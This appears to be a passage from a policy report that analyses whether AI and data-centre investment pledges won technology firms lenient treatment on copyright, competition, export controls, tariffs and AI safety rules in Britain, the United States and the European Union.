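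McCluggage also thought the pause might be a way to press the government for support and clearer policy. If so, it was a polite public threat to withhold investment. The timing is consistent with this, since the pause came 34 days before the King's Speech. But the threat, if it was one, achieved little on the rules that OpenAI mentioned. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan was still describing copyright law as a bar to training. Compare the Cloud's *UK Sovereign AI Push Runs Into Its Own Energy Policy* reports that data centres also remained outside the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme, which lowers energy costs for heavy industrial users. The King's Speech did omit an AI bill, but the Conservative peer Chris Holmes had predicted this beforehand, and he wanted a bill partly because he thought clear rules would help data centre builders.

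OpenAI's pledge cannot have secured the earlier concessions, because ministers had proposed the copyright exception and twice delayed the AI bill before the company signed anything. They abandoned the exception while the pledge still stood. If OpenAI hoped that Stargate UK would win it softer copyright law, the project failed to do so, and the company may have paused it partly for that reason. But the listing and the electricity bill are enough to explain the pause on their own.

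### Competition

Microsoft's £2.5bn pledge of November 2023 looks at first like payment for approval of its takeover of Activision Blizzard. In April that year the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked the $69bn purchase of the games maker because it feared that Microsoft would dominate the market for games streamed from data centres. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the decision bad for Britain. Weeks later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said that regulators should understand their wider responsibility for economic growth. The CMA cleared the purchase on 13 October, and 48 days later Microsoft promised to spend £2.5bn on British data centres over three years.

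However, the CMA cleared a different deal from the one it had blocked. Microsoft agreed to sell the rights to stream Activision's games in most of the world, including Britain, to a French rival, Ubisoft, for 15 years. This directly addressed the CMA's objection, so it is hard to call the clearance lenient. Eight days after the pledge, the CMA also began asking whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger it should investigate. Microsoft may still have held back the announcement until the deal was cleared, or ministers may have known about its plans and encouraged a compromise. Notes of ministers' meetings with the company in the summer of 2023 would help settle this. Without them, the changed deal is enough to explain the clearance.

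Ministers put more pressure on the CMA after the change of government. Starmer told investors at a summit in October 2024 that he would make regulators take growth seriously. On 21 January 2025 Reynolds, then business secretary, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. In May 2025 the government published a "strategic steer", a statement of priorities that asks the CMA to support growth and investment. The CMA is expected to take account of a steer but doesn't have to follow it in a particular case.

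Ministers clearly intervened at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and they said they wanted investment. The change is much harder to connect to a particular firm. Amazon Web Services had pledged £8bn four months before a former Amazon executive became the CMA's chair, which raised suspicions. If the appointment was in return for that pledge, Amazon should have fared better under the new chair than companies that had pledged less.

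The record since then is mixed. On 10 October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in online search, 24 days after the company announced its £5bn. Later that month it gave the same status to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, although Google had joined the September package and Apple had not. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft both avoided an investigation of their cloud businesses by making voluntary commitments. Only Microsoft then faced a new investigation, and on 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving it strategic market status for its business software in its *Proposed decision* (2026).

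So Amazon has done better than Microsoft, but the comparison rests on two companies, and the new case concerns business software, where Amazon is a minor seller. Google's treatment is more informative, because within a month of making a pledge it received the label it had most reason to avoid. Microsoft's much larger pledge of $30bn didn't prevent the October 2026 proposal either. The CMA had decided to apply the criteria in the law it enforces, as the theory of independent regulators predicts.

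Pledges or ministers could have more effect after designation, so counting only designations could miss leniency. Strategic market status allows the CMA to impose conduct rules but does not itself impose any, and Apple and Google offered voluntary commitments over their app stores after receiving it. The CMA must make its final decision on Microsoft by 13 February 2027, and any conduct rules would come after that. Parliament may also change how the CMA works through the Competition Reform Bill in the May 2026 King's Speech. The bill aims to make investigations faster and more predictable and to reduce burdens on business, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

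### The tax that Washington wanted gone

Britain's decision to keep its digital services tax suggests that American trade pressure is not the main cause of British leniency. If it were, the tax should have been the first concession, because American companies pay most of it and Washington has complained about it since Britain introduced it in 2020. Britain kept the tax through the trade agreement of May 2025, the state visit that September and the reported suspension of the technology deal in December, when American officials were said to be frustrated by a lack of progress on the tax and on food standards.

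The contrast with the AI bill suggests that pressure works better on some rules than on others. Abolishing the tax would cost the Treasury about £800m a year, or £4bn over five years, and the chancellor would have to announce the loss in a Budget. Shelving a bill costs the Treasury nothing, and nobody can say for certain who is worse off. Britain kept the tax and dropped the bill, as a government would if it wanted to please Washington with the least visible loss.

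This makes trade pressure a serious alternative to pledges as an explanation for the safety delay of February 2025, but it explains the other decisions poorly. Ministers gave up the copyright exception in March 2026, three months after the suspension, even though they then had the most reason to offer American firms something. The CMA designated Google and Apple a few weeks after signing ceremonies with Trump. Pledges don't explain these decisions either. Neither pledges nor trade pressure changed the rules much where creators, taxpayers or a regulator with its own legal duties stood in the way.

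### The Data Centre Covenant

On 28 October 2026 the government published terms of its own. John Healey, the chancellor, announced the Data Centre Covenant with the Budget, about ten days after Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton became public. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by 2030. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), it encourages all data centres to meet five tests, and requires "strategic" ones to meet them if they want extra help:

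1. **Electricity.** Data centres should cover the energy costs they create, so that households don't pay them, and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request.
2. **Communities.** Strategic sites should agree a plan for substantial local investment, in addition to what planning law already requires of developers.
3. **Environment.** New sites should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better. This is the total electricity a site uses divided by the amount its computers use, so 100 MW of computers should need no more than 130 MW in all.
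4. **Jobs.** Developers should create lasting jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers, including makers of AI hardware.
5. **Security.** Data centres should strengthen Britain's security.

In return, the government offers strategic sites faster grid connections and help with planning (Bot Mutiny, *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres*, 2026). The exchange is openly stated, but the government is mainly offering a scarce service, and the Covenant doesn't relax any rule on AI safety, copyright or competition. It deals with the obstacle that held up Loughton, but it also imposes some costs that companies such as OpenAI had hoped to reduce. A firm that paused a project because British power was too expensive now has to show that its data centre won't raise other customers' bills.

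A UK government policy paper on AI Growth Zones promised to reserve grid capacity for the zones and take it away from speculative projects. On 15 October 2025, a month after the state visit, ministers laid a draft change that would let data centre developers ask central government, instead of the local council, for a planning decision. The industry had asked for this, and the technology trade body techUK welcomed the government's agreement in *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. The change came soon after £31bn of pledges and fits an exchange better than anything ministers did on copyright. But it would benefit every data centre developer, including those that had pledged nothing, and Labour had been promising faster planning decisions since before it took office.

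Scarce grid power gives the government a better bargaining position than it had when it was only collecting pledges. Data centres held at least 80 GW of contracted grid offers in 2025, more than 13 times the 6 GW that ministers want by 2030. Those projects can't all be built, and the developers know it. A government that decides who gets power first can ask for something in return, and a company's threat to leave carries less weight when another can take its place. This works only if the government can deliver the power. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, pointed out a day after the Budget that projects were also stuck in planning, and Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, asked whether the scheme would make much difference.

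The terms also leave ministers a good deal of discretion. When the Treasury published the Covenant, it hadn't defined which data centres are strategic. A vague definition would let ministers give the label, and the earlier grid connection that comes with it, to whichever firm made the most impressive announcement, whereas a narrow one with published criteria would make companies compete to meet the tests.

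## The United States: export controls, chip tariffs and AI safety rules

In Britain, nobody has publicly named a firm whose pledge bought a particular rule. In the United States, an unnamed source came close to doing so in April 2025, about a planned limit on selling one Nvidia chip to China. Export controls protect national security and do nothing to make AI models safer, but they are a good test of whether pledges buy lenient rules because the government can change them without Congress and can license one company's sales while refusing another's.

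### A dinner and a promise

Since 2022 the US government has restricted the AI chips that American firms may sell to China, and Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the H20 too.

*Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), published by the broadcaster NPR on 9 April, relied on two unnamed sources who knew the government's plans. Officials had worked on new limits on the H20 for months and were ready to impose them that week. On 4 April Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1m. The White House then put the limits on hold. One source said this happened after Nvidia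 had promised the administration new investment in American AI data centres.

The pause ended on the day NPR published its story, when the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to a stock exchange filing (Nvidia, 2025). Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. That same day Nvidia announced that it and manufacturing partners including Foxconn would produce up to $500bn of AI equipment in the United States over four years. The next day it disclosed the licence requirement and said it expected to lose about $5.5bn on H20 inventory and orders.

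The licence requirement confirms what NPR's sources said about officials planning limits. The claim about investment is much weaker, because only one of the two sources made it, and that person is reported as saying that the pause came after the promise, not that the promise caused it. A third person blamed delays partly on a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to NPR, and Nvidia declined to comment.

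Bayes' theorem shows how little one such source can support once the rest of the story is known. Take the 30% prior used earlier, and treat the report as twice as likely if there was an exchange as if there wasn't. The probability of an exchange rises to 46%. Then add the licence requirement. A government that had just traded its limits away would rarely impose them within five days, perhaps in one case out of ten. A government that had paused them for some other reason might do so half the time. The probability becomes

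(0.3 × 2 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.41 ≈ 15%

This estimate is half the prior. The inputs are guesses, but anyone who argues for a much higher estimate has to explain why the government would break its side of the bargain so quickly. One possible explanation is that Huang's promise won a pause from the president, but officials who wanted the limits then prevailed. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, publicly called for strict export controls on 14 April.

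The promise in the NPR story may also not be the one Nvidia announced. *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune article, treats them as the same. But NPR's source spoke of data centres, while Nvidia announced more than a million square feet of factory space to build and test chips in Arizona and supercomputers in Texas. Goldman also says Huang was seeking a deal to soften the chip tariffs Trump was preparing. A promise to manufacture in America makes more sense as a response to tariffs than to export limits.

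### From a ban to a share of the revenue

In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia and its American rival AMD that it would license their sales to China after all. The timing fits an exchange better this time, because the $500bn pledge had been public for three months. Huang had also used the pledge when lobbying Trump. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he told Trump in the Oval Office that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best chips and that the ban helped Chinese competitors. He also agreed to spend $500bn on making chips in the United States instead of Taiwan.

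The White House gave a different reason, saying it had relaxed the limits partly because China had eased its own restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and defence companies need. If that was the deciding reason, the American government traded concessions with the Chinese government, and no company's investment played a part.

The treatment of AMD helps to choose between these accounts. In April the Commerce Department restricted AMD's MI308 chip as well as Nvidia's H20, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July it relented on both, although AMD had made no pledge of comparable size and officials could have licensed Nvidia alone. Equal treatment fits a trade deal with China, or a change of mind about the whole policy, better than a reward for one firm. The pledge could still have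 played a part, since Huang may have persuaded Trump to adopt a general policy that also benefited AMD.

In August the exchange became explicit, although the government asked for money rather than investment. Officials said they expected 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. Yet the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia warned investors that any such request might expose the company to lawsuits. The warning was reasonable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By late August Nvidia had received licences but had not shipped any H20s under them, according to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief.

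China had accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so giving up 15% of its revenue from a fully restored Chinese business would cost the company only about 2% of its total revenue. The Treasury would receive nothing unless the chips were sold, which gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that its own officials had called a security risk.

Trump repeated the arrangement in December 2025 with a larger share for the government. He said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200. These chips are made in Taiwan, and the government could use the tariff to collect its share when they passed through the United States on the way to China.

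| Date | Decision on sales to China | What Nvidia had offered | Score against the government's previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 April 2025 | Limits on the H20 reportedly put on hold | A reported promise of data-centre investment | Delayed, by five days at most |
| 9 to 14 April 2025 | Licence required, then made indefinite | $500bn of American production, announced on 14 April | Unchanged, since the planned limits took effect |
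| July 2025 | Licences promised | The same pledge, and months of lobbying | Softer |
| August 2025 | Licences granted | 15% of revenue expected | Softer, for a fee |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | 25% of the value | Softer, for a larger fee |

After the pledge, the government made a strict decision in April and a lenient one in July, so the pledge alone explains neither. Between the two decisions, the state of trade talks with China changed and Huang spent more time with the president.

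### Gifts as a rival explanation

When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026, the senators who accused him of buying favours talked about gifts. In her opening statement, Warren listed $1m for Trump's inauguration, $1m for the Mar-a-Lago dinner and $25m for the ballroom Trump is building at the White House (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). She said the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports instead of enforcing the law, and that Huang had lobbied successfully against tighter limits in the previous year's defence bill.

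A gift costs a firm the full amount, while a pledge to spend money it would have spent anyway costs it nothing, even if the pledge is 20,000 times larger, as $500bn is next to $25m. Such a pledge is a cheaper way to please a president, but a less convincing one if the president knows this. Nvidia made both a gift and a pledge, and also lobbied, so it's impossible to tell from its case which of them mattered. The White House announced the ballroom about two weeks after the July reversal, so the government didn't have the $25m in hand when it relented, though the gift could have been a reward for that decision or an inducement for later ones.

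Huang rejected the charge. According to *Sex-Mad CEO Cornered Over Mar-a-Lago Dinner With Trump* (Tomazin, 2026), a tabloid-style Daily Beast report, he acknowledged the inauguration donation and his presence at the dinner but denied paying $1m to attend. He said the $25m was a gift to the country, not to Trump. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, but conceded that smugglers were taking computers containing its chips into China. Nvidia's compliance would not show that the rules were strict enough, since a firm can obey a rule it has helped to weaken.

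During the hearing, Trump wrote that the government's investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should carry on with his work if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Trump and Huang are plainly close. When Huang briefly lost his job in November, Trump phoned him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered Nvidia's board reassurance from officials (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This is evidence of favour towards Huang, but it doesn't show why the government changed a rule in July 2025.

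Better evidence may emerge. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify on 17 December. A message in which an official ties H20 licences to the $500bn would be the conclusive evidence that the British records lack. If investigators with access to both sides' records find no such link, that would be much stronger evidence against one than an outsider's failed search.

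### Tariff relief for building in America

Tariffs are the one area where the American government has openly offered better treatment in return for investment. On 6 August 2025, at an event where Apple raised its American pledge to $600bn, Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States, and at that stage a promise to build seemed to be enough.

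The official proclamation that followed in January 2026 was narrower. The White House set a 25% tariff on a small class of advanced chips and said it "would not apply" to chips imported to help build up America's technology supply chain. Use in American data centres comes first on the list of exempt uses compiled by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Importers have to show where the chips are going but don't have to have pledged anything, so foreign companies and companies that never appeared beside the president qualify on the same terms as Meta or Microsoft.

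The exemption is worth a great deal all the same. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that $143.2bn of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 while paying almost none of the tariff. If the tariff had covered all of them, it would have come to

0.25 × 143.2 = 35.8

or about $36bn in six months. The true saving is smaller, because many of those machines contain chips outside the taxed class. Most of it goes to the firms that build the most data centres, which are also the ones that made the largest AI pledges. This is at best an implicit exchange with a whole industry. The government wanted data centres, and taxing their most expensive parts would have slowed them down whether or not anyone had pledged to build them.

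Chip makers face a stricter condition. The same proclamation recommended a second, broader tariff after trade negotiations, with an "offset program" giving preferential treatment to companies that invest in American chip production. The trade agreement with Taiwan, also from January 2026, shows how such a program would work. Taiwan's companies promised $250bn of direct investment in the United States, and its government promised at least $250bn in credit guarantees. In return, the companies would receive preferential tariffs tied to "verified" American capacity, according to the National Law Review. While a Taiwanese company builds a plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying the tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance drops to 1.5 times.

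A company building an American plant for 20,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month could import 50,000 a month free of the tariff during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Because the allowance grows with American capacity, the company has a reason to build more than it had planned. The allowance falls once the plant is finished, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts, but here the two sides agreed at the start that the investor's position would weaken.

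This is an explicit exchange, with a written condition that officials can check and an allowance that is easy to withdraw. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the clearest beneficiary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (July 2026) credited the agreement with raising TSMC's American commitments to $265bn. The other $165bn, or 62% of the total, had been announced earlier, including $65bn before Trump took office.

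Under this bargain, companies have been investing to avoid a tariff that did not yet exist. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the government was due to receive a review by 1 July that could lead to the broader tariff, and had published nothing by late August. In early September Lutnick still described the policy as work in progress, and said that firms producing in the United States would pay no duty while others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)). Bhagwati's theory of quid pro quo investment describes this behaviour. The Japanese firms of the 1980s that Blonigen and Feenstra studied were responding to a similar threat, whose outcome depended on the president.

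A data centre may not earn an AI company the same protection. The plans under discussion in August could extend tariffs to servers and base exemptions on investment in chipmaking, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. A cloud company that had pledged hundreds of billions for data centres could then pay more, while a chip maker with one new factory paid less. Technology groups warned that the higher costs would slow data-centre construction, which is a threat, on behalf of a whole industry, to withhold investment.

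The administration also trades tariff relief for investment outside technology. In July 2026 Trump signed a proclamation cutting tariffs on aluminium for companies that expand American smelting, as Chen (2026) reported in *Trump offers tariff relief to aluminum producers investing in US smelters*. This government is clearly willing to trade a rule for an investment and to say so publicly. That makes any suspected exchange involving AI safety more plausible. It also makes the lack of an announced AI safety deal stronger evidence against one, because an administration that boasts about its tariff bargains has less reason to hide a similar one, at least where voters wouldn't object to the concession.

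### The September dinner

On 4 September 2025 Trump hosted the heads of the large technology companies for dinner at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Tim Cook of Apple and others took turns describing their spending plans in front of the cameras, with Zuckerberg giving a figure of $600bn. In his opening remarks Trump told them, "We're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity", and also mentioned permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders' Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025).

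Pledges and favours were thus discussed on the same occasion, whereas no record shows that this happened during the British state visit. But Trump was describing an existing policy. An executive order of July 2025 had offered faster federal permits to data-centre projects that met one of several conditions, such as a commitment of at least $500m in capital spending. The order therefore linked investment to a lighter rule in writing. Any large developer could meet the spending condition with a single site, so a company gained nothing under the order by promising $600bn instead of $500m. The larger pledge may have earned goodwill, which is A in the decision model.

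An executive can praise the president's energy policy at a televised dinner, but would find it awkward to ask for a safety rule to be dropped or a merger approved. Such requests are better suited to private meetings, so the dinner is weak evidence in either direction about safety rules.

State governments' decisions limit a president's promise on electricity and permits. Goldman reported in April 2025, a day after Nvidia announced its Texas factories, that the state's Republican legislature was about to add a six-month review for new data centres to protect the power grid. Although Texas had received one of the biggest pledges in the country, it enacted a law in June tightening a rule on large electricity users that affected data centres.

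### The AI order that Trump had already promised to cancel

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. On 21 January, the partners behind Stargate announced their $500bn plan at the White House.

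The timing rules out the idea that Stargate bought the revocation of Biden's AI order, unless the talks began more than a year before anyone has suggested. The two events were a day apart, which makes them look like an exchange, and the firms undoubtedly knew the revocation was coming, but so did everyone else. Trump had said in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The earliest large AI pledge to his incoming administration was probably the $100bn that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, announced beside him in December 2024, a year after Trump first took the position.

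The score for the reporting duty depends on the baseline. The duty was "dropped" relative to the Biden government's policy, but the score is "unchanged" relative to what the new president had told voters, because he did what he said he would. His statements to voters are the right baseline for judging whether investors altered a decision, while Biden's policy is the right one for judging what the country lost.

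Causation may still have run the other way, with lenient rules attracting Stargate. That is unlikely for the first site, because construction at Abilene began in June 2024, under the Biden order. At the announcement, Trump offered to use emergency powers to help with electricity, which was far more useful to the companies than relief from a duty to file reports.

### The campaign against state AI laws

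The United States has no federal law on AI safety, so the rules that American developers worry about come from the states. Federal attempts to limit those rules through Congress, the White House and the courts have not yet succeeded.

The House of Representatives voted on 22 May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, as part of a large budget bill. Abiri notes that the ban's supporters warned of losing the AI race to China without it. They included Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI and Google had also invoked the race with China that March. In the Senate, Cruz tried a softer version, under which the federal government would have openly offered investment for leniency by tying $500m for AI infrastructure to states' willingness to suspend their rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

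Trump then acted on his own in December 2025 with an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. An order can't repeal a state's law, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains, Colorado was the test case in court in late October 2026.

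In the opening section of the December order, the president credited his administration's earlier deregulation with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment, and argued that state rules endangered America's lead over its adversaries. He thus claimed that lenient rules had produced the pledges, not that the pledges called for lenient rules, and he named no company that would cancel a data centre if the states kept their rules. His claim about investment depends on the accuracy of the White House's tally.

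The industry's better-documented offer is access to its models. In its March 2025 advice on the government's AI plan, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with a federal body on testing and security and receive relief from state laws in return. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 offered a similar exchange. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to suspend state laws on AI development for three years while requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Neither proposal depended on investment in data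 centres. As in Britain in late 2026, what helped the firms most in bargaining over safety was the government's wish to examine their models.

Meanwhile, the states continued to make rules. California, home to most of the leading developers, passed a law in September 2025 that requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Its governor signed it 25 days after the White House dinner. Threatening to build in Texas instead would give firms little leverage, because the law applies to their models wherever the data centres are.

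### Testing agreements and a new Congress

In May 2026 the federal government moved slightly back towards oversight. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reported that the three companies had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, in some cases with safeguards reduced or switched off so that officials could look for dangerous abilities. The New York Times had reported the day before that the White House was considering a working group with power to review new models before public release.

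Microsoft and Google are among the largest investors in American data centres, so any freedom from safety testing that their pledges won them was incomplete. The agreements are voluntary, however. On this report's scale, they are stricter in practice than the January 2025 policy but no stricter in law, and the companies may have signed partly to make a binding review less likely. Engadget's writer suggests fear was another motive. The Pentagon had sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

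Anthropic's treatment is evidence against the view that investment buys protection. It announced $50bn of American data centres in November 2025, but within months a disagreement over how the military could use its product had left it in a worse position with the government than firms of its size usually face after breaking the law. Its pledge was small compared with Microsoft's or Meta's plans, so the case doesn't prove that larger pledges are useless, but it suggests that the administration cares more about cooperation than about data centre investment.

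The November 2026 elections will also test this. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto bills, so the laws most likely to pass are those Republicans also want.

Export controls come closest to that. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Scott described the committee as "of one mind" on national security and named three Republican colleagues whose proposals he wanted in this year's defence bill. According to Warren, Huang had successfully lobbied to have such provisions left out of the previous year's bill. Nvidia's $500bn pledge stood in both years, so if the limits pass this time,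 the reason will be the smuggling scandal and the election rather than the pledge.

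## The European Union, India and Australia compared

In Britain and the United States, the governments that welcomed the pledges also decided on the rules. In the European Union these roles are mostly separate: companies pledge money to member states such as France, while EU institutions pass the laws on AI and police the largest platforms. A pledge to France can therefore soften an EU law only if it influences the French government, which must then influence the rest of the Union.

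### France's €109bn

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109bn for AI in France, much of it private money (Fortune, 2025). Three pledges made up between €60bn and €80bn of this, or 55% to 73%. The United Arab Emirates promised between €30bn and €50bn for a data centre campus. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, promised €20bn, including up to €15bn for data centres, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, promised an initial €10bn.

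Fluidstack's pledge was the first to fail. The company announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers to build a 1 GW site. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* gave 2026 as the opening date for the first phase. In March 2026 Fluidstack reportedly dropped the site, at Bosquel in northern France, along with a second project south of Paris tied to the French AI developer Mistral. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) links the decision to larger contracts the company had won in the United States. Local authorities reopened the Bosquel site to other bidders.

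The Emirati money is going to a €50bn campus in Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. The Emirati investment fund MGX is paying for it with Mistral, Nvidia and France's state investment bank. The plans show 11 buildings that would use about 850 MW, and the first phase is due in 2028, according to the Terra Daily article *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. In June 2026 the backers were still explaining the project to residents. Another large site, at Montereau, should start operating in 2027, according to EDF, the state-owned electricity company. Of these three sites, only one was due to open by late 2026, and it had lost its developer.

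Officials measure progress by how many sites have a developer. In January 2026 they had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). More than three-quarters of the 13 developers that had made announcements had secured a site or were securing one. But according to the same release, developers wanted 28.6 GW of power, and only 5.8 GW of that, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment to connect it. Bosquel was then one of five "fast track" sites, and Fluidstack left within two months.

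Even a connection agreement overstates what a data centre will use. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) reports that France's grid operator found eight data centres connected since 2016 had contracts for 800 MW and used only 120 MW, or 15%. If the same share of the 5.8 GW were used, France would have about 0.9 GW of running demand. Newer AI sites may fill faster, because their owners have ordered chips for them.

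New pledges arrived before companies had delivered the old ones. At the Choose France summit in June 2026, the Japanese investor SoftBank promised up to €75bn for 5 GW of French data centres. The Next Web's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026) puts the summit's total at about €93bn across 71 projects. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives more than €110bn for AI and data centres alone, so the two totals must count different things. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, treats only €45bn as firm, all of it from SoftBank.

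A second event in November produced €42.5bn across all sectors, but only €14.9bn (35%) of that was for new projects, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). The largest data centre investment was a €3bn venture between the telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison, which plan to base it at Orange's existing sites.

### What the Union delayed, and what it tightened

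The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The changes became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation also tightened some rules, though newspapers usually describe it as a delay.

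| Rule | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Delayed by four months |
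| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must try to ensure a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support it | Softer |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stricter |
| AI products built on a company's own general-purpose model | Thin central powers | The Commission's AI Office may inspect premises, impose fines and charge daily penalties | Stricter |

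The high-risk duties fall mainly on companies that sell or use AI for recruitment, credit, education or medical devices. A company that only owns a data centre has no such duties, so delaying them did little for MGX, Brookfield or SoftBank. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, had applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not change that date. If large AI investors had bought a favour, they would most plausibly have wanted the Union to relax these duties.

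### Who asked for the delay

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Lawmakers didn't mention investment in the recital on the new dates. Their stated reasons seem at least partly genuine, since the standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline and a company would have struggled to prove that it met requirements that had no test yet. But lawmakers could have dealt with the same problem through a shorter delay, so the lateness doesn't fully explain why they chose 16 months.

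In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause on the EU's AI rules. Investment was part of their case for leniency, as they argued that a delay would show investors around the world that Europe was serious about simplifying its rules.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, had launched at the Paris summit with a promise that investors would put €150bn into European AI over five years. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen added €50bn and presented the total as a €200bn programme, InvestAI, described on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a Commission website. The €150bn is the only large pledge in the European record that investors addressed to the Union rather than to a single country, and five months later the group behind it asked the Union for a softer rule.

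That sequence is consistent with an implicit exchange, but the letter contained no threat to withhold the €150bn, and many of its signatories wanted relief for their own products. Airbus and ASML would have lobbied against burdensome product rules even without any investment pledges. Mistral is the most relevant signatory because it was also a partner in the Fouju campus, but it develops general-purpose models, and the delay did not apply to the duties on those.

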